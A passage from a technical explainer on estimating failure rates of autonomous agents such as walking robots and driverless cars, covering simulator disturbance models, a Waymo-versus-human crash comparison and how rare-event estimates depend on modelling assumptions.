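Many tests use a simpler model. In the 2026 walking-robot tests by He and colleagues, every shape of ground was equally likely, so the estimated failure rate applies to that artificial mix of terrain. The 2026 truck study by Warner and colleagues used pessimistic sensor noise, which is suitable for an upper bound on the failure rate only if more noise always makes the truck less safe.

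The tester should check a fitted model against recordings that weren't used to fit it. Matching the average speed or the average gust isn't enough, because failures depend on extremes and on sequences. For example, if 1,000 recorded steps contain 200 gusts, the tester should expect about 40 pairs of consecutive gusts if gusts are independent, and about 56 if consecutive steps have a correlation of 0.1. For traffic, the tester can compare the model with the recordings on how often drivers brake hard, how long they keep braking, and how often one driver's sudden braking makes the next one brake.

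Recordings of traffic with only human drivers don't show how people drive around the agent. They may follow a cautious agent more closely or cut in front of it more often. If so, the nominal model needs data from the agent's own operation, and the disturbances may change again if retraining changes how the agent drives.

### What road data can check

On a public road, the disturbances come from their true distribution, so there is no need to assume p. The largest body of such data for driverless cars comes from Waymo. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, July 2026) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024, excluding freeways. The three researchers are from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US organisation funded by car insurers.

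| | Waymo without a driver | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | about 50 million miles | about 222 billion miles |
| Crashes reported to the police, or serious enough to be | 64 | 900,509 |
| Rate per million miles | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Crashes with a known nonfatal injury | 14 | 330,541 |
| Fatal crashes | 0 | 4,895 |

Waymo's crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.25 to 0.40. Waymo must report many more minor incidents than human drivers do, so the researchers judged from the descriptions which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They call this judgement subjective, and they counted doubtful cases against Waymo. The injury comparison also favours Waymo because 31 of the 64 cars were empty.

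Data like these can expose a bad simulation of common crashes. Waymo's rate is based on 64 crashes, which gives it a relative error of about 12 per cent, so a simulator that put the rate at 0.5 per million miles for the same roads and software would clearly be wrong. The types of crash provide another check. In the two-vehicle crashes, another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo car 13 times, while the Waymo car rear-ended another vehicle only twice. A traffic model that reversed those numbers would be misrepresenting the other drivers or the agent.

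The same data provide very little information about deaths. Human drivers in the study were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce 1.1 fatal crashes on average, with a 33 per cent chance of none. With no fatal crashes over that distance, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. Showing that the rate is below the human one would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash, and measuring a rate equal to the human one with a relative error of 10 per cent would take about 4.5 billion miles.

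Waymo's mileage has grown a lot since the study period, so these numbers are becoming easier to reach. But its software and operating areas also change, so a failure rate pooled over many years averages over different agents and conditions. Failures that occur once in many billions of miles are still too rare to measure from driving data.

Two disturbance models can give similar rates for common events but very different rates for rare ones. In the gust example, the agent reaches position 2 in exactly 20 per cent of runs, whether the gusts are independent or have a correlation of 0.1. With correlated gusts, it reaches position 3 about 1.35 times as often as with independent gusts, and position 10 about 12 times as often. A simulator could therefore match the observed rate of mild incidents to within 35 per cent and still have a failure rate that is wrong by a factor of 12.

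### One rate, a range or a comparison

A regulator can compare a single failure rate with a limit, and another laboratory can check it by using the same disturbance model p. Publishing a nominal model also prevents developers from choosing whichever disturbances make their agent look safest. A range of failure rates is harder to act on, and its width depends on which alternative models the tester allows. If the tester allows every model within a generic Kullback–Leibler budget, almost any agent would fail a strict limit.

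A single rate can look far more precise than it is, so it is better to report a range. In the gust example, a tester could report 2.86 × 10⁻⁶ with a simulation error of 1 per cent after about 3,400 runs, although 1,000 recorded steps are too few to distinguish between 7 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵, even if the gusts are independent. Someone deciding whether to deploy the agent needs to know about this uncertainty, and computing the range by reweighting takes little computation.

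When two agents fail in similar ways, the ratio of their failure rates can be much less sensitive to the disturbance model than the rates themselves. A gust pushes the old gust agent up with probability 0.20 and the retrained one with probability 0.18, and the old agent fails 3.1 times as often. If these gusts are 10 per cent more common for both agents than the model assumes, both failure rates rise almost threefold, but their ratio rises only to 3.2.

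When two agents have different weaknesses, their ranking can depend on the disturbance model. Suppose a second agent is unaffected by gusts but fails whenever a sensor fault occurs, which happens once in 100,000 runs. If gusts are independent, the second agent fails about three and a half times as often as the first. If gusts have a correlation of 0.1, the first fails more than three times as often as the second. Even a tester who reports only a comparison should therefore reweight both agents' runs to plausible alternative disturbance models and say whether the ranking changes.
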